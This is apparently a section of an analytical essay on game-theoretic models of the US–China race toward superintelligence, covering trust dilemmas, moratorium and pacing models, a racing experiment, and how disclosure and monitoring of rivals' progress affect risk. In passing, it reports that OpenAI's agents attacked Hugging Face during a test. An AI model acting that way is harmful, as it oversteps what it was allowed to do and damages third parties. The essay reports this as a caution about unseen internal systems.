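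Which game a government is playing depends on what it expects from racing, not on how it feels about its rival. A government that detests its rival is in a trust dilemma if it thinks that racing would probably end in disaster even without competition, while a friendly government may be in a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks superintelligence is safe and enormously valuable. The two games can look the same from outside, because countries that race out of fear behave much like countries that race for gain. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts that the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed arms races as both kinds of game in 1978.

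### What puts racing alone above mutual restraint

A country that races alone has a good chance of victory and some chance of catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, models when that gamble is worth taking. Suppose that victory is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −9, and the status quo, in which neither side builds superintelligence, is worth 0. With a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. That is better than mutual restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20 percent chance, racing alone is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, which is worse than mutual restraint, so the game is a trust dilemma.

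The crossover in this example is 10 percent. It would be 1 percent if catastrophe were 99 times as bad as victory is good, and 50 percent if catastrophe were exactly as bad as victory is good. The post replies to Hunter Ash, a supporter of racing, who wrote that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%".

The crossover does not depend on how bad losing would be, because a country does not lose when both hold back or when it races alone. But the worse losing would be, the surer a government must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

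A commenter pointed out that superintelligence might let an individual leader live almost forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who expects that much from victory would accept a higher risk and also see the status quo as a serious loss.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, compare accelerating with a baseline pace, which is closer to pacing than to a moratorium. In their model one of the countries always builds AGI. The first gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a shared cost c if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

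(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.1. The left side is 32, so accelerating is tempting unless the shared cost is higher. If the runner-up could copy most of the winner's gains, raising B to 80, the left side would fall to 8. The chance of recovering from second place therefore matters as much in this model as the danger of the technology.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and slower development greatly benefits both countries in the meantime. It weakens as AGI approaches, because a country that expects to win in the next round has little to fear from later punishment.

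### The model of Roussel and colleagues

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. Two of the seven work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but anyone can check the algebra. They use four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard in computing power, research and wealth combined.
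- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W and a catastrophe is worth −C to both countries.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how far luck can override the capability gap.

If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

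P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

In the model, a country that races improves its chance of beating a rival that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent risk of losing control of the system it has built. A country that wins after pausing builds a safe system.

Take a simplified case in which the countries are level and W is 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. Suppose that racing against a pausing rival lifts a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9, and that a race brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe whoever wins. Racing is then worth

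0.9 × 0.85 − 0.15C = 0.765 − 0.15C

This is more than 0.5 only while C is below about 1.8.

The formula in the appendix to the paper gives a slightly higher threshold, because it counts the risk only when the racing country wins. The risk is then 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 percent. In general, a country should pause alongside a pausing rival once C exceeds

W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) / (1 − s) − 1

Here s is the 0.85 chance that a racing winner stays in control, P is the country's chance of winning when both countries do the same, and B is the boost from racing. Raising the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the odds by nine, so e^(−B) is 1/9 and the threshold is 1.96.

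Now suppose the rival races. If both race, each gets 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C, or 0.425 − 0.15C. A country that pauses instead has only a 0.1 chance of winning, so it gets 0.1 − 0.135C. Pausing is better only if C is above 21.7. The threshold is so much higher because a country that pauses alone gives up most of its chance of winning and reduces the risk of catastrophe by only 1.5 percentage points.

The table gives the payoffs to one of the two countries for three values of C:

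| Outcome | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.63 | 0.09 | −3.29 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −4.08 |
| It pauses, rival races | −0.04 | −0.58 | −3.95 |
| Kind of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Pausing is always better |

A country in the trust dilemma needs less trust as C rises. When C is 2.5, it should pause only if it is at least 80 percent sure that its rival will. That threshold falls to 38 percent when C is 5 and 14 percent when C is 10.

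Because a safe loss is worth 0 when W is 1, C measures how much worse catastrophe is than defeat. A C of 2 means that catastrophe is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it. An American who thinks living under Chinese dominance would be hardly better than extinction has a C near 0 and should race. Someone who thinks America could recover from defeat, but humanity could not recover from extinction, has a much higher C. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about this comparison, which no experiment can settle.

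### Four worlds and the size of the lead

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible situations into four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, both countries pause, because catastrophe would be so costly that neither gains by racing.
- In Preemption, both race. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- In Trust, both would pause if each were confident that the other would.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

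Subversion can arise only if one country is well ahead. The next table uses the paper's lower value for uncertainty, 0.1, and keeps W at 1. With these values, a country at parity raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent if it races while its rival pauses.

| Frontrunner's chance if both do the same | Frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races when C exceeds | Laggard pauses if the frontrunner does when C exceeds |
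|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 73% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 88% | 1.4 | 3.6 |

As the lead grows, the frontrunner finds it easier to pause alone and the laggard finds it harder to follow. At 73 percent, a Trust world still exists when C is between 2.8 and 4.3. At 88 percent, it no longer exists. The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races when C is between 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause when C is above 3.6.

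If the United States were in the last row, it could rationally pause while China raced. Its chance of winning would fall from 88 to 62 percent, but the risk of catastrophe would fall from 15 percent to less than 6. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to work on safety. But nobody knows how many months of lead would give a country an 88 percent chance of winning, and six to eight months may be far too few.

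*Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier study of races between states, gives less reason to worry about laggards. In its model, a laggard that is not very capable leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. It cuts corners on safety when it is close behind and the two countries are very hostile. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard will risk racing however far behind it is if C is low enough, because racing always multiplies its odds of winning by the same factor.

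### How much the assumptions matter

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the prize, W, is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds at parity fall from 1.6 to 0.8 when the rival pauses and from 8.9 to 5.9 when it races. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, has a larger effect, lowering them to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations someone always wins. A higher σ only makes the winner more random, so a country gains less by racing.

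The 15 percent risk is a judgment that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The surveys did not measure how much of that risk comes from racing. In the simplified case with a 0.9 chance of winning, reducing the racing risk to 5 percent would raise the threshold for mutual restraint from 2 to 7.9, while increasing the risk to 30 percent would lower the threshold to 0.5. Safety research that makes racing less dangerous therefore also makes it more tempting. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that extra risk-taking can weaken or reverse the benefit of safer technology.

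The model describes two careful projects better than it describes the moratorium in the paper's title. Two countries that "pause" in the model still compete, and one of them gets superintelligence safely, so mutual restraint is worth 0.5 to each on average. Under a real moratorium, nobody would build it. If both countries valued a world without superintelligence at only 0.2, C would have to exceed 4.2 rather than 1.96 before mutual restraint beat racing alone.

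Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the new government institutes for AI safety. These are signs of growing concern, but they mostly reflect how likely people think a disaster is, which the model holds fixed at 15 percent. Most of the evidence also comes from Western countries and predates the Trump administration's shift toward faster AI development.

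### When a shared catastrophe does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, the first country to deploy AGI keeps control of it with probability π and gains a prize V. Otherwise, both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The first country also pays I for the project. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

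Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose π is 0.85, I is 1, V is 5 and D is 100. The leader expects 4.25 − 15 − 1 = −11.75, while the follower expects −15. Deploying AGI therefore has a negative expected payoff, but letting the rival deploy it is worse. On its own merits, the project would be worthwhile only if the prize exceeded 18.8, yet a country afraid of coming second will go ahead for any prize over 1.2. The paper calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If D rose to 1,000, the upper limit would rise to about 178 and the lower one would stay at 1.2, so a greater danger would widen the range in which countries race against their own interests.

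The same cancellation can happen in the model of Roussel and colleagues. If the 15 percent risk applied no matter who won, a country facing a racing rival would get 0.425 − 0.15C by racing and 0.1 − 0.15C by pausing, so racing would be better for any value of C. The threshold is 21.7 instead of infinite only because a careful country might still win and would then build a safe system.

The models differ mainly in what happens when a country waits. In the bleaker model, its rival deploys at once, with the same chance of disaster, so waiting protects nobody. Roussel and colleagues allow the rival to wait too, which removes the danger. A country with a lead of several months also gains by waiting, even if its rival never stops. If another month of safety work raised π from 0.85 to 0.90, it would reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 5 in the example above, and the rival would still be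 behind.

So the models may describe different stages of a race. *Strategic Preemption* notes that it studies a race already under way, while Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins. If so, two countries that want an agreement should reach it well before either is ready to deploy. In the last weeks before deployment, each might reason that its own choice won't affect whether the catastrophe happens.

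The problem gets worse when a country believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks it has an 85 percent chance of keeping control and its rival only 75 percent. With D at 100, beating the rival is worth an extra 10 for the added safety alone, and the country would deploy even if the prize were worthless. *Strategic Preemption* calls this the "saviour premium". Many Americans who distrust Chinese safety standards reason this way, and the worse they think a catastrophe would be, the more reason they have to hurry. The premium vanishes if neither project is actually safer, and each side has an obvious motive to overrate its own safety.

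The paper suggests two remedies. A developer could post collateral and forfeit it for deploying AGI without an independent safety certificate. The collateral would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to remove the problem completely. The paper says posting that much is impossible, though a smaller sum would help. The other remedy is to share the prize. If the winner had to give its rival half, neither would have a reason to be first. But as with Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China, nobody could make a dominant winner keep its promise.

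### A race in the laboratory

Both models assume rational governments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead had people play a racing game in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338.

In every round, each player chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe work moved a player forward one step, and unsafe work one and a half. Unsafe work also paid better in the short run. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2.

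The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe work, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The table shows the average earnings of players who made the same choice in every round, and how often the real participants chose unsafe work from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Only this player unsafe | Both always unsafe | Only the rival unsafe | Unsafe choices |
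|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 56% |

If players stick to one choice throughout, the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent face a trust dilemma. Players in these groups would have earned far more if they had all worked safely than if they had all worked unsafely, yet they chose unsafe work more than half the time. They had some reason to, because a player could win the whole prize by working unsafely in just one round. In a nine-round race, that carried only a 10 percent risk of a setback, even in the group with the highest risk.

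Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that players' general taste for risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were much more likely to choose unsafe work after their opponent had done so. In one of the simpler analyses, an opponent's unsafe choice more than doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe work in the next round.

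The evidence for the finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. In the fullest analysis, when both players had just chosen safe work, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe work against a safe opponent, those further behind were less likely to make an unsafe choice. The researchers found these patterns after their predictions failed, so another experiment needs to test them. The patterns also don't prove that one choice caused the next.

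Players risked only their own small winnings, so the experiment did not test how people behave when a catastrophe would harm everyone. Presidents also have advisers, months to decide and far more to lose. Still, players responded strongly to their opponent's last move, which fits a trust dilemma and suggests that restraint, like recklessness, can spread when the other side sees it.

### What two-player models leave out

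Roussel and colleagues let countries choose only between racing and pausing. They suspect that a third choice, continuing with more attention to safety, might sometimes be best. Their equations can be used to test this by letting a country choose any risk between 0 and 15 percent, with its speed rising in proportion. In the simplified case, with C at 10 and a rival racing at full speed, racing is worth −1.08 and pausing −1.25, but slowing enough to reduce the risk to 12 percent is worth −1.04. A country that would never pause alone might therefore gain by slowing down a little.

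The same freedom makes an agreement harder to keep. With C at 3 and both countries pausing, each gets 0.5. A country that broke the agreement by racing at full speed would get only 0.36, but one that secretly accepted a 5 percent risk would raise its chance of winning to 68 percent and its payoff to 0.54. Inspectors would therefore have to detect modest violations as well as a crash program. These figures depend on the assumption that risk rises linearly with speed. If the last bit of speed brings most of the danger, slowing down a little would be a better trade-off.

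Treating each country as one player also leaves out competition among its companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects to be worse off as a result. If American companies are in this position, the US government could reduce the danger by setting common rules or limiting the number of competitors, whatever China does. But merging the leading laboratories would concentrate power, which is also dangerous.

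Domestic politics can also change the payoffs. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year presidential term. A president who announces a breakthrough gets the credit before the next election, while a later administration may have to deal with the disaster, so C is effectively lower for that president than for the country. Elections also make American promises less reliable, since China has to trust the next president as well as the current one.

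Finally, the models assume that each government knows the other's value of C. Suppose that C is 1 for Washington and 5 for Beijing. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would pause if Washington did, but it sees Washington racing and races too. Americans then take the Chinese program as proof that China would have raced anyway. The same thing can happen if C is 5 for both but each believes it is 1 for the other.

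This danger is realistic because China may not be racing at all and because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, assessments of AI's capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Katzke and Futerman may be right that the underlying game is a trust dilemma, but the two countries would still race if either government believed it was in a prisoner's dilemma. Learning about each other's progress could correct the mistake or, as some models suggest, make the race more dangerous. Chinese laboratories' behavior during an American slowdown would be better evidence of China's preferences than their behavior during a race, when China would hurry whether it was motivated by fear or ambition.

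## How knowledge of a rival's progress changes the risk

Knowing exactly how far a rival has come makes a government harder to surprise, but it can also make a race more dangerous. Someone who decides alone can ignore information that doesn't help. In a race, both sides act on what they learn, and each knows that the other is doing the same. Two rivals who discover that they are level may both take risks that neither would have taken if they hadn't known.

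Formal models of such races suggest that learning a competitor is close behind can be dangerous, while quick and believable news that it has slowed down usually helps.

### Why ignorance can be safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and many later studies start from this model. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

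A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. When e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **Unknown capabilities.** No team knows any team's capability, even its own. It knows its staff and budget but not how hard the problem is.
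- **Private capabilities.** Each team knows only its own.
- **Public capabilities.** Every team knows everyone's.

In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1, if capabilities are private, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2, up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead. A leader that is 0.8 ahead accepts a 20 percent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.1 ahead accepts 90 percent. The runner-up could overtake a careful leader by taking fewer precautions, so the leader reduces its own precautions until overtaking it is no longer worth the danger for the runner-up.

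The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability, μ | Enmity, e | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

As μ rises, talent and resources matter more and cutting corners matters less, so every kind of race becomes safer. But the risk falls much faster when capabilities are private. In the last row, a team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is below 2. Such a team wins only when both teams are below 2, which happens 4 percent of the time. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the gap is less than 1, which happens 19 percent of the time.

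Extra competitors widen the difference. Increasing the number of teams in the last row from two to five raises the risk from 10 to 22 percent if capabilities are public, because the top two teams are more likely to be closely matched. The risk falls to about half a percent if capabilities are private, because a weak team is less likely to win. Several companies in each country are now near the frontier, so this effect could matter.

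In this model, complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private or public knowledge, but it is no longer an option. Armstrong and colleagues thought it described AI research in 2013, when nobody knew which route would work. Companies can now measure how quickly their models improve, so the practical choice is between private and public knowledge. The first row of the table shows that public knowledge can be safer when rivals don't hate each other much and cutting corners helps them a lot.

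### How much a small lead decides

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a state with a higher score is likelier to win but can still lose. Its chance of winning follows the same curve as in Roussel and colleagues' model of racing and pausing, with 1/σ replaced by a number m that measures how decisive a lead in score is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6, and 88 percent when m is 20.

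Revealing capabilities can lower or raise the risk, depending on how close the states are. If they learn that they are far apart, the leader can be careful without losing its lead, and the laggard sees that cutting corners on safety would gain it little. If they learn that they are close, both cut corners to get ahead.

The calming effect is stronger when luck plays a large part. Even a state that knows it is level with its rival then gains little from a small advantage, so it keeps most of its precautions. Under secrecy, weak states must guess how far behind they are, and some gamble. When small leads decide the race, the alarming effect can be stronger, because either side can win a level race by being slightly more reckless.

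In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9 and maximum capability is 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that. The added risk from openness doesn't keep growing as m rises, however. With no luck involved, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 percent for these values, whether knowledge is public or private. With a maximum capability of 3, as in the table above, openness can double the risk. Whether openness raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on facts about the technology that no one has measured for AI.

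Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear program: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Capabilities public | The space race: high risk | Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

South Africa finished its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without setting off a race. When Sputnik showed Americans that they were slightly behind, they sped up. Most countries that could have built a bomb knew they were far behind the nuclear powers and accepted peaceful nuclear technology instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that Moscow might have prevented the American missile buildup by credibly revealing how few missiles it had.

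These cases make the model easier to understand, but they hardly test it. There is only one case for each combination, and South Africa was not racing a particular rival to the same goal. The missile case supports the narrower point that an exaggeration can do as much harm as a real advance when a government can't check a rival's claims.

The model also suggests that the best policy changes during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their work on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the US government could forecast when it would have a bomb. It could now predict what extra effort would gain, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American economic output.

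AI may have gone through a similar change. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about language models could cause needless haste, since experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Many now expect it much sooner. If they are right that extra effort brings predictable progress, the model implies that announcing a close race is more dangerous than it used to be. In that case, analysts who put Kimi K3 a couple of weeks behind the American frontier gave companies a stronger reason to cut corners than those who put it six months behind.

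Public knowledge can help rivals reach an agreement, an advantage that both models leave out. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong and colleagues' model the option for companies to promise part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. Suppose two companies regard each other's victory as equal to a disaster, and the leader is 0.5 ahead and accepts a 50 percent risk. If both have pledged half the prize to good causes, and consider money going to those causes only 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the risk falls to 20 percent because losing is no longer as bad.

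Bova and colleagues found that companies that know each other's capabilities are often willing to accept a wider range of such pledges than companies that don't. The pledges take effect only if every competitor joins, and the winner has to keep its word. If those conditions are met, the result suggests that openness could be harmful in an unregulated race but useful in a negotiation.

### Seeing that a rival has stopped

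A government may know roughly how good its rival's models are without knowing whether the rival has slowed down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied how quickly each side needs to notice when the other slows down. In their model, two companies advance a technology at the same speed. Each can stop at any time but can't restart. Advancing the technology risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning money from what they have built.

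If each company sees the other's decisions immediately, both stop developing by the point where continuing for another moment would raise a company's profits by a smaller proportion than the risk it adds. A company that has reached this point can safely stop first, because its rival will notice and have no reason to continue.

Delay makes stopping first costly. Until the rival notices, the company that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to a disaster. If news travels slowly enough, both companies may race until disaster strikes. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, this can happen when the rate of detection is below

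rα / (λ − α + β)

In this formula, r is the rate at which companies discount future profits, α is the growth in profits from a company's own progress, β is the loss from its rival's progress, and λ is the danger of continuing. If r is 0.1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and λ is 1, the threshold is 1/15. If time is measured in years, the companies could race forever only if a stop took more than 15 years on average to detect. If detection is faster than that, both eventually stop, though each would prefer to stop second and may hold out for a while.

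That result assumes each side is certain the other is rational. Under that assumption it looks reassuring, since intelligence agencies would surely notice within 15 years. To relax the assumption, Fudenberg and Koh let each company suspect that its rival will keep going whatever happens. Many Americans suspect this of China, and Chinese officials may suspect it of the United States.

Suppose each company sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. With the same values as before, the outcome depends on the average time it takes to detect a stop:

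| Time to detect a stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Willing companies may stop together at once, or both may race to disaster |
| Between about 2.3 years and 7 months | Both race to disaster |
| Less than about 7 months | Endless racing is no longer certain and becomes less likely as detection improves |

Better monitoring can therefore increase the risk before it reduces it. When detection is slow, a company that keeps racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped runs a great risk, so it may as well stop at the agreed moment. Faster detection makes waiting less risky, so each company prefers to race until it has proof that the other has stopped, and neither stops. A company is better off stopping first and letting its rival follow only when detection is faster still.

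In the example, better monitoring can rule out a joint stop only if each side puts the chance that the other would stop between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, a joint stop remains possible however good the monitoring is. Very low trust is a more serious problem, and monitoring can't make up for it. Two companies that would both be willing to stop may still race to disaster if each doubts the other would. When each puts the chance that the other would stop at 8 percent, the risk of this outcome can be as high as 30 percent even with instant detection.

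### Hidden models and pacing

A complete stop is closer to a moratorium than to pacing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models something closer to Amodei's proposal. In its model, each company can choose any speed and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster is possible only while the most capable AI is ahead of safety research. Companies that pace themselves develop AI exactly as fast as safety research allows.

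In the model, a company deploys each advance after a fixed delay, and rivals learn of the advance only then. A company that breaks a pacing arrangement can therefore race unseen during that delay. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed and the delay is six months, the company gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond.

Whether pacing survives depends on the danger as well as the delay. The following figures use profit and discount rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, but assume a constant risk of disaster whenever AI is ahead of safety research:

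| Chance of disaster in a year of running ahead | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 39% | None: companies race even if they see everything |
| 53% | About 3 months |
| 59% | About 7 months |
| 63% or more | Any delay |

These numbers come from an example and are not forecasts. The companies in it are so impatient that they value a dollar of profit next year at about five cents today. If they valued it at 30 cents, the three-month limit would rise to ten months. The more instructive result is that visibility matters most when the danger is moderate. If companies see little danger, they race even when they can see each other's progress, and if they see enough danger, each holds back in its own interest. When the danger is moderate, seeing a rival's progress without delay makes pacing possible, but both companies may still race.

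Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. This is a better argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators than the argument that they keep companies honest with the public, because it gives companies a reason to want the evaluators. A company that wants to slow down benefits if it can prove that it has done so.

The model is too optimistic about hidden work because it assumes that internal AI systems are harmless until they are deployed. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If a secret system can cause a disaster before outsiders know it exists, a long delay hides that danger as well as the cheating.

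### Warnings that reveal progress

A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model can warn the people who need to defend against it. Competitors can take the same warning as a sign that the company has a very capable model. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) works out when a competitor will respond by speeding up.

In Ding's model, a laboratory can publish proof of a danger without directly disclosing its progress. A rival then decides whether to bring forward its next big investment. Catching up is worth more if the laboratory has made an advance, but the proven danger makes hurrying more likely to end in an accident that harms both. The rival accelerates if the laboratory is likely enough to be ahead that the expected gain from catching up exceeds the cost, including the extra risk.

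In Ding's worked example, catching up is worth 10 to the rival if the laboratory has made an advance and nothing if it hasn't. Hurrying reduces the rival's payoff by 3, and the proven danger reduces it by another 3, so the rival should accelerate only if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance of an advance. Of all laboratories that find such a danger, 70 percent have made an advance, so a warning from a randomly chosen one would lead the rival to accelerate.

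Laboratories decide whether to publish a warning, and those with a real lead have more to lose if the rival accelerates. Only 18 percent of them publish one, compared with 28 percent of the others. This selection lowers the chance that a laboratory which issues a warning is ahead to exactly 60 percent, where the rival is indifferent between accelerating and not. It accelerates after 61 percent of warnings. The most advanced laboratories, whose discoveries defenders probably most need to hear about, are the most likely to keep quiet.

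Paying laboratories to report doesn't easily solve this. In the example, a moderate reward leads to more warnings and reduces the risk of an accident. A large reward leads so many advanced laboratories to report that the rival accelerates after every warning, raising the risk above what it would have been with no warnings at all. An official who checked only the warnings' accuracy, or how advanced the reporting laboratories were, would see almost nothing wrong.

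Reporting works better if laboratories can also warn defenders through a confidential channel, which reaches fewer defenders but keeps the report from the rival. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report then do so privately. The rival accelerates after only 8 percent of public warnings, instead of 61 percent, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much. These results depend on the channel not leaking.

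Ding also shows that if a laboratory gains nothing from a warning except a lower chance of an accident, its voluntary warnings make everyone safer on average, even when they provoke a rival, because the laboratory would not otherwise accept the drawbacks of giving them. But a laboratory can also gain publicity from a warning. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, Sam Altman described the presentation as "fear-based marketing". If he was even partly right, Ding's result does not guarantee that the warning made everyone safer, though it may still have done more good than harm.

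### What to publish and what to withhold

Anthropic warned the public about the danger of Mythos Preview, restricted access to the model, and sent details of unpatched flaws to the people who could fix them. It also published some of the model's test scores, which directly showed competitors how good the model was. Defenders needed the warning and the flaw details much more than the scores. Ding's results suggest that a company should try to separate the information defenders need from information about how good its model is.

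OpenAI expanded its own restricted-access program for cybersecurity work soon afterward. This is weak evidence of a chase, since the program had existed since February and giving defenders access is different from speeding up research. Ding gives a clearer example of a company reacting to a rival's progress. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Rumors were enough to prompt that effort, so a company can't count on secrecy to prevent a chase. Rumors may even be worse than a warning, because rivals learn from them that someone is ahead but not that hurrying is dangerous.

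Because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, competitors learned that Anthropic had sped up but not how. News of a speedup makes rivals hurry. Anthropic was probably right to withhold its methods, because a rival that could copy them would be closer behind, and a close race is more dangerous. Withholding evidence about whether the acceleration is continuing is harder to defend, because rivals who can't see a slowdown won't respond to one. Anthropic's 14-day speed limit can reassure a competitor only if someone the competitor trusts confirms that Anthropic observes it.

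The central conflict is between transparency and security. To show that it is holding back, a country has to let its rival see what its laboratories are doing. But an inspector who can check a training run may also learn how it works and where the computers are. That knowledge could help a rival catch up or sabotage the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. Secrecy protects the lead the United States would need to slow down safely, but it also prevents China from knowing that the United States has slowed down.

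Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy and to make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. With more secrecy, each side takes longer to see what the other is doing, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

Evaluators could ease the conflict by reporting what a company does without revealing its algorithms. They might certify that a company has trained no model above an agreed size, or that it has kept a new model out of its research for the promised period. Certifying that a company is holding back a model would still confirm that the model exists. Beijing would also have little reason to trust American evaluators invited by an American company.

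### Which information calms a race

Taken together, the models support a rough guide:

| What a rival learns | Likely effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The other side has slowed down | Calming | The news must be fast and believable |
| The other side is far ahead or far behind | Calming | The laggard must accept that cutting corners won't help |
| The two sides are almost level | Inflaming | Small leads must decide the race, and losing must be very costly |
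| The technology is more dangerous than expected | Usually calming | The warning must not reveal too much progress |
| Someone may have made a breakthrough | Inflaming | The rival must be unable to check, or have a chance of catching up |

News of danger can also fail to slow a race. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping removes the threat of disaster, but Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that remains dangerous after everyone has stopped improving it. In that case, companies that already face a high risk have less future to protect, so raising the existing risk further can prolong the race. They have a reason to stop only if evidence shows that each additional step greatly increases the risk. Warnings about AI should therefore explain how much danger the next model would add, since alarm about existing models could encourage fatalism.

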